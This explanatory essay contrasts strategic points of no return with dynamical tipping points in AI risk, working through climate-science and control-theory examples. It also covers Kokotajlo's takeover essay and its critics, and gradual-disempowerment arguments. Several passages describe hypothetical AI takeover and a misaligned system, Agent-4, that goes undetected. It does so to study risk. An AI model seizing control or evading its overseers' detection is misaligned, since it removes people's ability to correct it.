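# Strategic points of no return and dynamical tipping points in AI risk

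## Two meanings of "too late"

People who warn about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) often say that at some point it will be too late to prevent it. "Too late" can refer to a strategic point of no return or a dynamical tipping point. A strategic point of no return is the moment after which a given group, with the actions open to it, can no longer make a significant difference to a given outcome. A dynamical tipping point is a threshold past which self-reinforcing change carries a system from one lasting state to another. Either can occur without the other, because the first depends on what people can do and the second on how the system behaves. Both ideas are older than the AI debate, and much of the careful work on them comes from climate science, ecology and control engineering.

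### A canoe above a waterfall

A canoe is drifting down a river toward a waterfall. Two hundred metres above the lip the water moves at 1 metre per second. It speeds up smoothly from there and reaches 5 metres per second at the lip, so that

speed = 5 − 0.02 × distance to the lip,

with speed in metres per second and distance in metres. The banks are sheer rock, and the only way out is back upstream.

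By the formula, someone who can paddle at 2 metres per second gains ground on the current anywhere more than 150 metres from the lip. At 150 metres she can just hold her place, and any closer she goes over the falls however hard she works. For a stronger crew that can paddle the same boat at 4 metres per second, the limit is 50 metres. A canoe drifting from the 200-metre mark passes the weaker paddler's limit after about 35 seconds, passes the stronger crew's after about 70, and goes over the lip at about 80. So a weaker paddler who looks up after 40 seconds can no longer avoid the falls, even though she is still about 40 seconds from the lip.

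The river's current speeds up by the same 2 centimetres per second with every metre, so a surveyor who charted it without knowing who was in the boat would have no reason to mark 150 metres or 50. The paddler adds a threshold, because her effort and the current balance at 150 metres. Just above that point she creeps upstream, and just below it she slips back faster and faster. The balance point depends on her being there, so a chart of the river alone would not show it.

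Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, use almost the same example, with ducklings instead of a canoe. They distinguish the default flow, which carries a duckling that does not swim, from "management", which is the swimming. In their mathematics, the capture basin of a chosen target is the set of places from which some available course of action still leads to it. For the weak paddler, the capture basin of the calm water upstream is everything beyond 150 metres.

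### Resting states, folds and hysteresis

A tipping point in the strict sense requires a system with more than one stable state. *Key concepts*, a primer on tipping points (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023), illustrates this with a chair. If you lean back a little, the chair returns to upright, but if you lean back too far, you fall to the floor and stay there. Between these two states is a balance point, where the slightest nudge determines which one you end up in.

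One short equation captures all of this:

dx/dt = h + x − x³

Here x is the state variable, the quantity the model describes. It could be the tilt of a chair, the size of an ice sheet or, in a model of AI, the share of decisions humans can still reverse, each on a suitable scale. The control parameter, h, is a changing external condition that affects how x behaves. The left-hand side is the rate at which x changes, and a resting state is any value of x at which that rate is zero.

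When h = 0, there are three resting states, at −1, 0 and +1. If x is moved from −1 to −0.9, its rate of change is about −0.17, so it falls back to −1. That state is therefore stable, and by symmetry so is +1. If x is moved from 0 to 0.1, its rate of change is about +0.1, so it moves further from 0. This middle state is the chair's balance point. Every negative starting value leads to −1 and every positive one to +1. A resting state's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system, left alone, settles into it. Here the border between the two basins is at 0.

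If the system starts at −1 and h slowly rises, the lower resting state moves up and the balance point moves down toward it. At h = 0.3 they are at −0.79 and −0.34, so the gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.45. At h = 0.385 they meet at x = −0.58, and both vanish. This is a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of a system's resting states as a control parameter passes a critical value. Börner and Dijkstra, in *To tip or not to tip*, describe the fold as a stable state colliding with the boundary of its own basin.

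Past the fold, only one resting state remains, at about +1.15, and x moves toward it. Between −0.58 and +0.58, the rate of change increases with x, so this stretch is the self-reinforcing part of a tipping point.

Suppose someone then lowers h to 0.3. The lower resting state exists again, but the system stays in the upper state's basin. Even when h is back at 0, the system rests at +1, whereas it rested at −1 before h was raised. It drops back only when h falls below −0.385, where the upper state vanishes in a fold of its own. Hysteresis is this need to push the control parameter back well beyond the original threshold before the system returns. Lenton and colleagues give the example of the Greenland ice sheet. Once warming has melted it, returning to the preindustrial temperature would not bring it back, because regrowth would require a climate colder than the preindustrial one.

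The cubic is a crude simplification, but a widely used one. *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (2021) describes cubic equations as the common way to model a system that tips and shows hysteresis, and puts the folds at plus and minus the square root of 4/27, which is the same 0.385. The folds determine which resting states exist, but not when the system moves. Börner and Dijkstra, who are trying to settle a long dispute over what "tipping" should cover, point out that a system can tip long after its control parameter has crossed a threshold, and can avoid tipping if the crossing is brief.

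Nor is a fold always necessary. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish three routes to tipping:

- A control parameter crosses a bifurcation, and the system loses the stable state it was in.
- Noise knocks the state out of its basin, although the basin is still there.
- Conditions change too fast for the state to follow, although a stable state exists at every moment.

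Noise and a rising control parameter often combine to tip a system. In the cubic, a push must exceed 1 to dislodge the system at h = 0, but 0.45 is enough at h = 0.3. A noisy system whose control parameter is rising steadily therefore usually tips before it reaches the fold.

A system can also tip solely because conditions change too quickly. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) describes a model of grazing animals and the plants they eat. If the plants' growth rate rises slowly, the animals thrive. If it rises by the same amount too quickly, the plants become overgrown before the animals can crop them, and the animals feed poorly on them and die out.

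The cubic cannot tip from speed alone if only h changes. At x = −0.58 the rate of change is h − 0.385, which is negative as long as h stays below the fold, so a system resting in the lower state cannot rise past that value however abruptly h increases. Whether a system can tip from speed alone therefore has to be established case by case.

### The four blanks in a point of no return

"It is too late" has a definite strategic meaning only once someone specifies who is acting, which actions they can take, which outcome is at stake, and what chance of success counts as enough.

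In the canoe example, the point of no return depends on who is acting, which actions are counted, and which outcome matters. It is 150 metres from the lip for the weak paddler and 50 for the stronger crew. In the AI case, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defines it for people working to reduce AI risk, and a government or a laboratory might get a different date. The actions matter because, from 140 metres, the weak paddler reaches the lip in about 41 seconds if she drifts and about 135 if she paddles. On her own she only postpones the fall, but if a friend on the cliff can get a rope to her within two minutes, paddling saves her, and 140 metres is not too late. If the aim is to survive, even going over the lip does not settle the outcome, because people sometimes survive the drop. And if the current varies unpredictably, no line separates safe from doomed, so one has to choose how good the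 odds of success must be for it not to count as too late.

*The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) estimates the latest year in which policy makers can start cutting emissions and still meet a temperature target. Its main answer is 2035, assuming that the share of renewable energy then rises by 2 percentage points a year and that the goal is a 67% chance of keeping warming below 2°C in 2100. Changing these assumptions changes the date, even though the climate in the model stays the same. The date moves to 2045 if the share rises by 5 points a year, and to 2051 if emissions stop overnight, which is the physical extreme. At the slower pace, the deadline was 2022 for a 95% chance of staying below 2°C, and 2018 for a 67% chance of staying below 1.5°C.

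Reports of such results often leave some of the blanks unfilled. The University of Oxford's headline *Governments urged to act by 2035 to keep global warming below 2°C* gives the actor and the outcome, but the other two appear only in the text below. There, Rick van der Ploeg, who co-wrote the study, also warns that even the slower pace would be a large change from current rates. The blank for actions is therefore open to dispute, because governments may not be able to carry out a policy that is physically possible, and the date depends on whether such policies count.

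Aengenheyster and colleagues estimate that if governments adopt the slower policy in 2040, five years after the supposed point of no return, they still have a 47% chance of staying under 2°C. The point of no return is the year in which the odds fall below a chosen threshold, and action can still matter after it. A government that gave up in 2036 because it was "too late" would have badly misread the result.

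Even writers on dynamics define a point of no return relative to particular actions. For O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, it is a point at which reversing the trend in conditions no longer prevents tipping. Their definition considers only that action. Someone who could also bring in new animals might have longer to prevent tipping.

A system can have a point of no return without a fold or any other tipping point. In *On determining the point of no return in climate change*, van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues (2017) ran two versions of a simple climate model, one with folds and one without. In each they looked for the first year in which even the steepest cut they allowed would leave the climate outside its safe range for more than 20 years, where "safe" meant a 90% chance of staying below a set temperature. On a middling emissions path, that year was 2088 with folds and 2095 without. The seven-year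 gap deserves little weight because the model is idealised.

A robot can also be well clear of an obstacle and yet unable to avoid it, because of its speed, its heading or the obstacle's own motion, as Derajić explains in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026). The paper's safety measure is the distance to the obstacle minus a correction for the robot's dynamics. If the model of the robot is right, a negative value means that no available manoeuvre will prevent the collision. For a car heading straight at a wall, the correction is the stopping distance. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from the wall, its score is minus 5, although it hasn't hit anything and no runaway process has begun.

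Crossing a threshold and losing the chance to act can therefore combine in four ways.

| | Someone can still prevent the outcome | Nobody present can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| **No threshold crossed** | A man leans back slightly in his chair, with his feet on the floor. | A driver who cannot swerve is 20 metres from a wall, in a car that needs 25 to stop. |
| **Threshold crossed** | The man has tipped past the balance point, but a friend behind him has a hand on the chair. | The man has tipped past the balance point, beyond recovering by himself, in an empty room. |

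## The strategic view: when people can no longer change the outcome

If AI systems were to seize political control of the world in 15 years, and nobody could stop them after year 8, a student who trained for 10 years to work on the problem would finish 2 years too late to help. Her schedule would look comfortable if she planned around the takeover, because she would finish 5 years before it.

Kokotajlo addresses this kind of career decision in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (October 2020). He argues that the date to plan around is the day "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". That day might come years before the milestones forecasters watch for, such as the first four-year period in which the world economy doubles, or the deployment of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that outperforms humans.

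The essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes the same point about existential risks (human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers). Ord says the effects of climate change lag so far behind their causes that people could pass the point of no return before the harm arrives. He advises concentrating on "the time when you can do something about it".

The argument is strong because it relies on few assumptions. Effort is worth something only if it changes what happens, so effort that starts after the last chance to change anything is wasted. This is true whether the catastrophe is sudden or gradual, and whether or not crossing a threshold causes it. Kokotajlo later added that a nuclear war or a pandemic could also bring a point of no return. Someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should consider points of no return from any cause, while a forecast about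 AI only needs to cover those that AI causes.

However, a group can lose its influence and still get a good outcome. A group's influence is the highest chance of a good outcome it can secure by acting, minus the chance if it does nothing more. A group that can raise the chance from 40% to 60% has an influence of 20 percentage points. If the chance is 99% whatever the group does, it has no influence but little to worry about, and even if the chance is fixed at 50%, things may still turn out well. So it makes sense to date a catastrophe to the loss of influence only when the remaining chance of a good outcome is low. Kokotajlo assumes that it is, and says of his first example that "it's already game over".

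### Three ways to run out of options

In that example, a superhuman AGI exists but is still confined. Nobody knows how to align it, or make it pursue what people want. Other developers will soon have their own versions, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. They will release an unaligned system, and only another unaligned system could oppose it. The AI conquest might take years, but it is already too late for people to prevent it.

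In the second example, many limited AIs, rather than a single powerful system, work throughout the economy and gradually speed up its growth. Their capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and AI makes so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow it down or to keep AIs out of positions of power. People who worry about the risk wish they had done more research, or built a political movement, when the opposition was weaker.

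In the third, AI is still not very capable, except at persuasion. Public debate has become so tribal that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously. Ideological factions hold their attention because the factions have more money and data, and therefore better persuasion tools. Kokotajlo adds a variant in which the risk reducers' own community falls apart or gets worse at finding the truth. The group would then have reached its point of no return even if nothing else in the world had changed.

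He doesn't use a bifurcation to argue for any of these, since he never describes two lasting states of society or a condition whose gradual change makes one of them disappear. The first is about time, as with the car too close to the wall, because persuading the other developers takes longer than they need to finish. The second is about one kind of progress outpacing another while politics prevents a slowdown. The third is about who can get others to listen.

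The second and third examples do involve feedback. AI earns money, and the money protects further AI development. Factions with good persuasion tools win attention, which could bring them more money and data. A model of either loop could include a fold, but feedback alone doesn't create one. Savings at compound interest, for example, grow by feedback from any starting balance, with no threshold to cross.

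All three examples are hypothetical. They show that people could lose their influence before a takeover, which is enough for the essay's argument, but they don't show how likely that is or how much time would pass between the two.

### The falling ball

When the forum LessWrong later reviewed its 2020 posts, one reviewer of *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* agreed that the time to prevent something comes before it happens. But the reviewer objected to treating the point of no return as a feature of the world, arguing that it is a feature of somebody's plans and exists only relative to a class of interventions.

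The reviewer's example is a falling ball with a mass of 1 kilogram. When does it become too late to stop it hitting the ground? The question has no answer until someone says how they mean to stop it. Say they have a net that breaks if the ball's momentum, its mass times its speed, is too great. The ball gains 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, so

momentum after t seconds = 9.8 × t kg m/s.

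A net that can absorb 20 kg m/s of momentum can catch the ball until about 2.0 seconds into its fall, and one that can absorb 40 kg m/s can catch it until about 4.1 seconds. If the ball falls from 100 metres and air resistance is negligible, it accelerates at the same rate through both of those times and lands at about 4.5 seconds.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to know the date first and choose a plan afterwards. As the reviewer says, it would be odd to use the ball's point of no return to work out how strong a net to buy, because that point depends on the net. Each net has its own deadline, which also depends on how long the net takes to fetch. Suppose the weak net is at hand and the strong one is 3 seconds away. Someone who wants the strong net has to set off by 1.1 seconds, but can wait until 2.0 seconds to decide to use the weak one, so the stronger net has the earlier deadline.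 An international treaty on AI might likewise have an earlier deadline than a single laboratory's safeguards, if it could stop more than they could but took years to negotiate.

The reviewer's second objection is that real influence is too complicated to have an identifiable last day. If a single event did end it, that would be surprising and need explaining. The reviewer suggests that some influence was lost when OpenAI launched, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything in 1960 to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. A pessimist about alignment should think that most of the loss has already happened. A takeover, by contrast, would be a physical event, and a later historian could give it a definite time.

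Kokotajlo accepted nearly all of this. He replied that his essay had tied the point of no return to a "we" from the start, and that he measures the loss from the influence the group has now, so earlier losses don't count. The point comes when most of that remaining influence is gone. He offered to label the idea a toy model if the essay got further in the review, although he thought most readers had understood it that way. He had also conceded in the essay that influence might fade over several years and that the fading may already have begun. The reviewer thought this gradual loss should have been the main point, with any single date as a rough approximation of it.

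Another commenter defended the essay, saying its useful message is that people's influence will shrink well before the end, and that plans which ignore this make no sense. The same commenter noted that whether there is a point of no return depends on what "could" means. In the loosest sense there almost never is one, because someone could always type out the code of a friendly AI, even though nobody knows what to type. A deadline is meaningful only if we count only the actions people can find as well as perform.

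### How steeply influence falls

Much of this dispute turns on the shape of a curve. Let a group's influence start at 20 percentage points and halve every two years:

influence after t years = 20 × 2^(−t/2) percentage points

It falls below 5 points after 4 years and below 1 point after 8.6, and no event marks either date. Two people who agree on all these facts could still place the point of no return more than four years apart if one sets the threshold for "significant" at 5 points and the other at 1.

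Measuring the loss from today's influence can keep moving the point of no return later. If "mostly dried up" means a loss of 90%, a group with 20 points will put its point of no return 6.6 years ahead. Four years later it has 5 points, and the same rule again puts the point 6.6 years ahead. On this curve, the date never arrives unless the group measures from a fixed starting point or uses an absolute threshold.

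The date would be clear if influence instead stayed at 20 points for six years and then dropped to 1 within a month, because every threshold between 1 and 20 would give the same month. The reviewer's surprising fact would then be true, and it would be natural to talk about *the* point of no return. A good check for a clear date is therefore whether very different thresholds give nearly the same one.

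Kokotajlo's first example comes closest to passing. Suppose the other developers will release their systems on a known day, and persuading them takes between 6 and 18 months, with every length in that range equally likely. A campaign that starts 18 months before the release will succeed, one that starts 12 months before has an even chance, and one that starts in the last 6 months has none, so influence falls from full to nothing over a year. If the release date is also uncertain, the fall is more gradual. The other two examples look more like the halving curve, since opposition grows with profits and public debate takes time to decay.

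The career advice holds even if there is no last day on which people can change the outcome. A student considering a four-year degree needs to know how fast influence is falling. If it halves every two years, a burst of work four years from now achieves a quarter of what it would achieve today, so the degree has to make her more than four times as effective to be worth the delay.

But influence may not fall steadily, or at all. One comment on the essay describes two possibilities. In the first, you can steer a little away from catastrophe today, less tomorrow, and after some decades only by a miracle. In the second, you know too little to help today, will know more tomorrow, and after some decades may know enough to really help. Both could be true at once, since people can learn to use their room for manoeuvre even as it shrinks, but the student's calculation includes only the shrinking.

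### Political will that might come back

In October 2025, five years after Kokotajlo's essay, a discussion of *AI timelines and points of no return* considered another way people might regain influence. *AI timelines and points of no return* proposes a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory still turn off powerful AI systems but lack the geopolitical will to do it. It describes this point as about as irrecoverable as a "hard" one and likely to come first.

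A commenter objected that political will comes and goes, so its absence may not be a point of no return. For example, Xi Jinping might decide that superintelligence has to be stopped and threaten nuclear war over it. Or AI might wreck the labour market and lead voters to elect opponents of AI, although the commenter worried that a four-year election cycle could be too slow. The author replied that the soft point of no return is a world so captive that no independent will to govern remains, which is worse than a passing lack of interest.

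Influence, as defined here, includes what a group could achieve by waiting for an opening. A group might be unable to achieve anything until political will returns. If there is a 30% chance that it will, and the group could then add 20 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, its influence today is 30% of 20, or 6 points. A lack of political will today therefore doesn't reduce the group's influence to zero unless political will has no real prospect of returning.

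The same example shows a weakness in using a threshold. If 10 points is the smallest amount that counts as significant, this group is already past its point of no return, yet it has a 30% chance of returning to the safe side with 20 points. For "no return" to be literally true, the threshold must be low enough that such a recovery is very unlikely.

The date of the point of no return also depends on what people know. Another commenter in the same discussion places it at the moment when people in power lose the ability either to detect an AI system's misalignment or to do anything about it. The commenter's example is from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo co-wrote, in which a misaligned system called Agent-4 comes under suspicion. In the version that ends badly, the commenter dates the point of no return to the decision that Agent-4 is innocent. If nobody had ever caught Agent-4, the date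 would be earlier, at the decisions that let it become misaligned and go unnoticed, such as using too little computing power for alignment checks, because people would have had no suspicion to prompt them to stop it later.

### Which states people can still save

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, has a formal version of the strategic view. It describes a system by its state x and the action u that someone takes, chosen from a permitted set:

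dx/dt = f(x, u)

A state's reachable set contains every state that some permitted course of action can lead to from there. If none of those states is good, it is too late to reach a good one.

Often the aim is to keep something good rather than to reach it. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin developed viability theory for this purpose. Its central concept is the viability kernel, the set of acceptable states from which at least one permitted course of action keeps the system acceptable forever. A state can be acceptable and still lie outside the kernel, in which case every permitted course of action eventually leads to an unacceptable state. For the car heading toward the wall, every position short of the wall is acceptable, but only those with room to stop are in the kernel.

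A made-up example shows how to find the kernel. A company runs on code written by AI. Errors in the code breed further errors at a rate of 10% a month, the staff can fix at most 5 a month, and the company can live with up to 100. If x is the number of errors and u the number fixed each month, then

dx/dt = 0.1x − u, with u between 0 and 5.

At 50 errors, 5 new ones appear each month and the staff can just keep up, so the viability kernel is everything from 0 to 50. At 60 errors, the company is still well within what it can tolerate, but the number keeps growing even if the staff do all they can. It passes 100 after about 16 months, or after about 5 if they do nothing.

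If the company can hire enough people to fix 8 errors a month, the kernel extends to 80 errors. Starting from 60, with existing staff working at full capacity, the company has about 11 months to get the new hires working before the count reaches 80. So 60 errors is too many only if the company can't hire. This is the same point the reviewer made about nets, in different mathematics.

The kernel has an exact edge only if the equation is right and nothing random happens, so it doesn't settle the objection that there is no last day on which people can influence the outcome. With random disturbances, the edge depends on the probability of success that someone requires, as the climate deadlines did.

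The kernel also lumps together systems that stay acceptable by themselves and systems that need constant work. Heitzig, Kittel, Donges and Molkenthin separate the two in a 2016 paper on the "topology of sustainable management", which they wrote with the Earth system in mind. They divide states according to what happens by default and what management can achieve. Their map includes these regions:

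- **Shelter:** the system stays desirable forever with no management.
- **Glade:** management can bring the system into a shelter without leaving the desirable states on the way.
- **Lake:** management can keep the system desirable forever, but the only way to a shelter leads through undesirable states.
- **Backwater:** management can keep the system desirable forever, but no shelter is within reach.
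- **Trench:** no management will ever make the system desirable again.

*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) makes the sorting automatic, with algorithms from viability theory.

A town below an ageing dam might be in a lake. The residents can patch the dam every year for as long as the town exists, or move out for several miserable years while engineers drain the reservoir and remove the dam. If they lose the second option, perhaps because the money for it is gone, the town is in a backwater. Patching still keeps the streets dry, but the town has passed a point of no return for becoming safe without it. A trench would be a different and much worse point of no return. Even with a complete map, anyone who says it is "too late" therefore has to specify for what, because people can lose the chance of lasting safety long before they lose the chance of staying safe for another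 year. If advanced AI is safe only while people keep watching it, then a world with such AI is at best in a lake or a backwater until someone finds a way to make it safe unwatched.

### Losing control and getting it back

Recent writing on AI uses the term "loss of control" more often than "point of no return". Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that this literature rarely explains what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Excluding foregone conclusions has much the same effect as the subtraction in the definition of influence, since a group gets no credit for what was going to happen anyway.

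On their account, a group is in control only if it meets four conditions. It must be able to set and revise its goals. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs what they call requisite variety, which is enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, including the ability to react in time. And the goals of its parts must agree well enough with one another. Kokotajlo's examples fit this scheme fairly well. The group in the first cannot react in time, the society in the second has parts with conflicting goals, and the persuasion tools in the third distort what people perceive and what they can agree to aim for.

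Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree. It depends on whose control is meant and on the level of the goal, so a hospital could lose control of its appointment schedule to a faulty AI system and still treat its patients. People can also lose control without the AI gaining it, because disruption is enough. They conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose some control, and that this potential has long existed.

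Their definition doesn't require the loss to be permanent. If the hospital goes back to paper, it regains control of its schedule. They also discuss a definition from Somani and colleagues (2025), which refers to human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic results. That definition doesn't specify whether people can recover either. Chin and colleagues report that Stix and colleagues (2025) do address recovery, by proposing to understand loss of control along two axes, severity and persistence. A strategic point of no return for keeping control would lie at the far end of the persistence axis, for a particular group and a very important goal.

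Losing or keeping control of an AI system is therefore not, by itself, evidence about whether people can still change the outcome. In Kokotajlo's first example, the AGI is still contained on the day the risk reducers lose their ability to do so.

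## The systems view: AI pushing society past a threshold

Another group of writers sees the main danger in how society behaves when AI disrupts it, which Kokotajlo's argument doesn't depend on. They think many AI systems, none of them a mortal threat alone, could together cause catastrophe by pushing society past the point where it can recover.

### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two routes to catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt disaster. On the "accumulative" route, smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience, its ability to absorb shocks and recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may change the climate irreversibly.

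The process begins with disturbances in many places, such as a bug in one AI model or a wave of deepfakes. These spread through the connections between systems, as the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. They then amplify one another, because one AI system's errors become another's input and feedback loops make the original disturbance larger. In one loop she describes, governments step up AI surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. As the damage builds up, society gets worse at correcting itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability. Eventually a modest shock can tip the whole system into a different state.

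Chin and colleagues suggest one reason resilience might fall. They argue that humanity has been resilient because its many parts tend to fail for different reasons. If hospitals, banks and ministries all came to rely on the same few AI models, a single flaw could hit them all at once.

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a "perfect storm" in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Distrust fed by years of disinformation makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

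The account explains how people could survive a shock in one decade but not in another. The cubic equation for tipping behaves similarly, since a push that the system survives at h = 0 can tip it once h has risen. The accumulated damage corresponds to the control parameter h, and the cyberattack corresponds to the push. She calls the attack "the tipping point", but on her account it is only the trigger. The threshold is the amount of accumulated damage at which an attack of that size becomes fatal.

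She puts the value of the critical thresholds outside the scope of her paper, along with any detailed use of catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual changes in conditions cause sudden jumps. She also leaves modelling the feedback loops to later work and calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis. Her paper therefore describes a kind of process but does not show that society has such a threshold or how close it might be.

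She answers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She argues that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. But the pandemic is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since trade and schooling resumed. Connections also let places that escape the damage help those that were hit.

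### When states and markets stop needing people

A government funded by oil revenue can ignore its citizens more easily than one funded by their taxes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use these oil-funded "rentier states" as a warning of what AI could do to governments generally.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. The importance of this need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending, so businesses have had to hire people and please them. Even a dictator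 needs people to staff the security services, and they can refuse orders.

If AI does most of the work, companies can produce and governments can raise taxes without much help from the public. Strikes then lose their force, and rulers have less reason to educate people or respect their rights. This can happen without anyone intending it or any AI seeking power. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to faster rivals, and countries that do so risk falling behind. Chin and colleagues likewise describe humanity's loss of control as a build-up of many small, often rational decisions to delegate.

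Kulveit and colleagues describe several ways in which the process could reinforce itself. Firms and workers who expect automation invest less in human skills, which makes automation more attractive. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion to win policies that increase their profits. Taxing AI companies to support everyone else would give people an income, but it can also add to the problem by making them dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

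People might stay rich while losing their say in how the world runs. In a worse case, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, leaving them struggling to meet basic needs even as the economy booms.

*Gradual Disempowerment* asks, as a research priority, what the "key thresholds or tipping points" are beyond which human influence is critically compromised, but it doesn't claim to have found one. The question presupposes that such points exist, but the paper's argument doesn't need them. If people's influence shrank in proportion to their share of the work, it could fall to nothing without crossing a threshold. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) repeats the question as a research priority and adds that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it.

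Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible", although they think people can still intervene now. These claims can both be true if something later prevents people from regaining influence. Their best candidate is the automation of police and armies. Rulers have always had to fear revolt, but AI surveillance and autonomous weapons might let them stop unrest before it threatens them. People who had already lost their economic leverage would then lose their last means of regaining it.

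*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes both this account and the accumulative hypothesis for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. The assumption matters because change past a tipping point continues by itself. If human influence declines only while AI keeps improving, the decline would stop when AI stopped improving. The paper also cites Krook (2025), who expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy that reaches a tipping point when humanity loses control of society to AI. But if the decline is irrevocable from the start, it is already permanent before it reaches that point.

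### A threshold for rebuilding lost capacity

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a more specific threshold, which concerns the capacity of human institutions to challenge and change what AI systems recommend. In this account, AI systems that compete for attention keep officials busy with visible crises. Human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive, so institutions delegate more decisions to AI. Their staff then get less practice at judging those decisions and lose the skill, which makes further delegation look sensible.

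The "reversibility threshold" is the point beyond which institutions can't rebuild the lost capacity through their normal processes. Past that point, rebuilding would require so much sustained spending that continuing to rely on AI would always look like the better investment. Sahoo expects the threshold to depend on how fast AI improves, how much institutions have delegated and where the losses fall, but leaves where it lies as a research question.

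The idea gives a concrete reason to expect hysteresis. A ministry can dismiss its analysts quickly, but if universities have stopped training analysts, reversing the decision won't let it replace them.

The accompanying simulations are less convincing. They put the threshold 15 to 20 years away on middling assumptions, and 8 to 50 years away across the range tested. Sahoo concludes that the threshold isn't an artefact of the numbers chosen, since every version has one, but it may be an artefact of the equation. In the middling case, capacity shrinks by up to 8% a year through delegation and by another 9% if it goes unused, and no term ever raises it. A quantity that keeps shrinking in this way will eventually fall below any threshold above zero. Without a recovery term, capacity lost before the threshold is also as hard to regain as capacity lost after it.

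Sahoo also says the model has two possible outcomes, and that human capacity survives if it starts high enough. But with nothing to rebuild that capacity, a high starting level only delays the decline, unless institutions delegate nothing.

As historical support, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and never recovered from the financial crisis. This is weak evidence of irreversibility, because Congress could have restored the money in any year and chose not to. The figures also need checking, because in them prevention is about 86% of all federal spending in 2007, when the whole budget was well over $2 trillion.

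### A dispute over the term

Climate researchers have been arguing for years about how broadly to use the term "tipping point". Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, complain that it now covers everything from ocean currents to social cohesion and food waste. The things it covers behave differently. Ice sheet loss is self-amplifying and irreversible, but it isn't abrupt on a human timescale. The decline of Arctic summer sea ice seems neither self-amplifying nor irreversible.

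A system may also tip without having a single threshold that scientists could in principle locate, despite what the word "point" suggests. In some climate models, a major Atlantic current sometimes collapses and sometimes doesn't under identical greenhouse gas emissions. The current may well have two lasting states, but no particular level of emissions separates them.

Kopp and colleagues think the problem is worse for societies. Social changes that look abrupt often have roots going back decades, so blaming the last event hides most of the causes. The same caution applies to the cyberattack in the 2040 scenario. People also keep fighting over the result of a social change, so we can tell only in hindsight whether it was irreversible. Calling a harmful change a tipping point can make it seem inevitable when it isn't.

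Kopp and colleagues also doubt that the term moves people to act. Kopp told the news site Grist that nobody will ever announce that "today is the day" the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing. He and his colleagues acknowledge that few studies have tested how the term affects people, and they offer the claim that talk of tipping points encourages fatalism as a hypothesis.

They recommend that writers specify whether they are using "tipping point" loosely, to mean a "point of no return", or in its full technical sense. They also recommend discussing abruptness, irreversibility and self-amplification separately.

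A 2026 synthesis by Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, defends the term but restricts it to changes with three properties:

- **Self-reinforcing feedback:** change causes enough further change to keep itself going.
- **Threshold behaviour:** near some set of conditions, a small additional change triggers a large shift.
- **Persistence:** the system doesn't go back by itself when conditions do.

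Feedback can propel itself only if its loop gain, the size of each further loss relative to the loss that caused it, is at least 1. Suppose a disaster destroys 10% of a city's emergency services. With a gain of 0.5, the losses are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and they never add up to more than 20%. With a gain of 1.2, the fourth loss takes the total past 50%.

Abrams and colleagues describe a real loop with a lower gain, in which one degree of Arctic warming melts enough sea ice to add another 0.3 to 0.5 degrees. By itself, this loop would turn one degree of warming into a total of 1.4 to 2 degrees and then stop. A feedback can therefore make a problem much worse without causing a tipping point.

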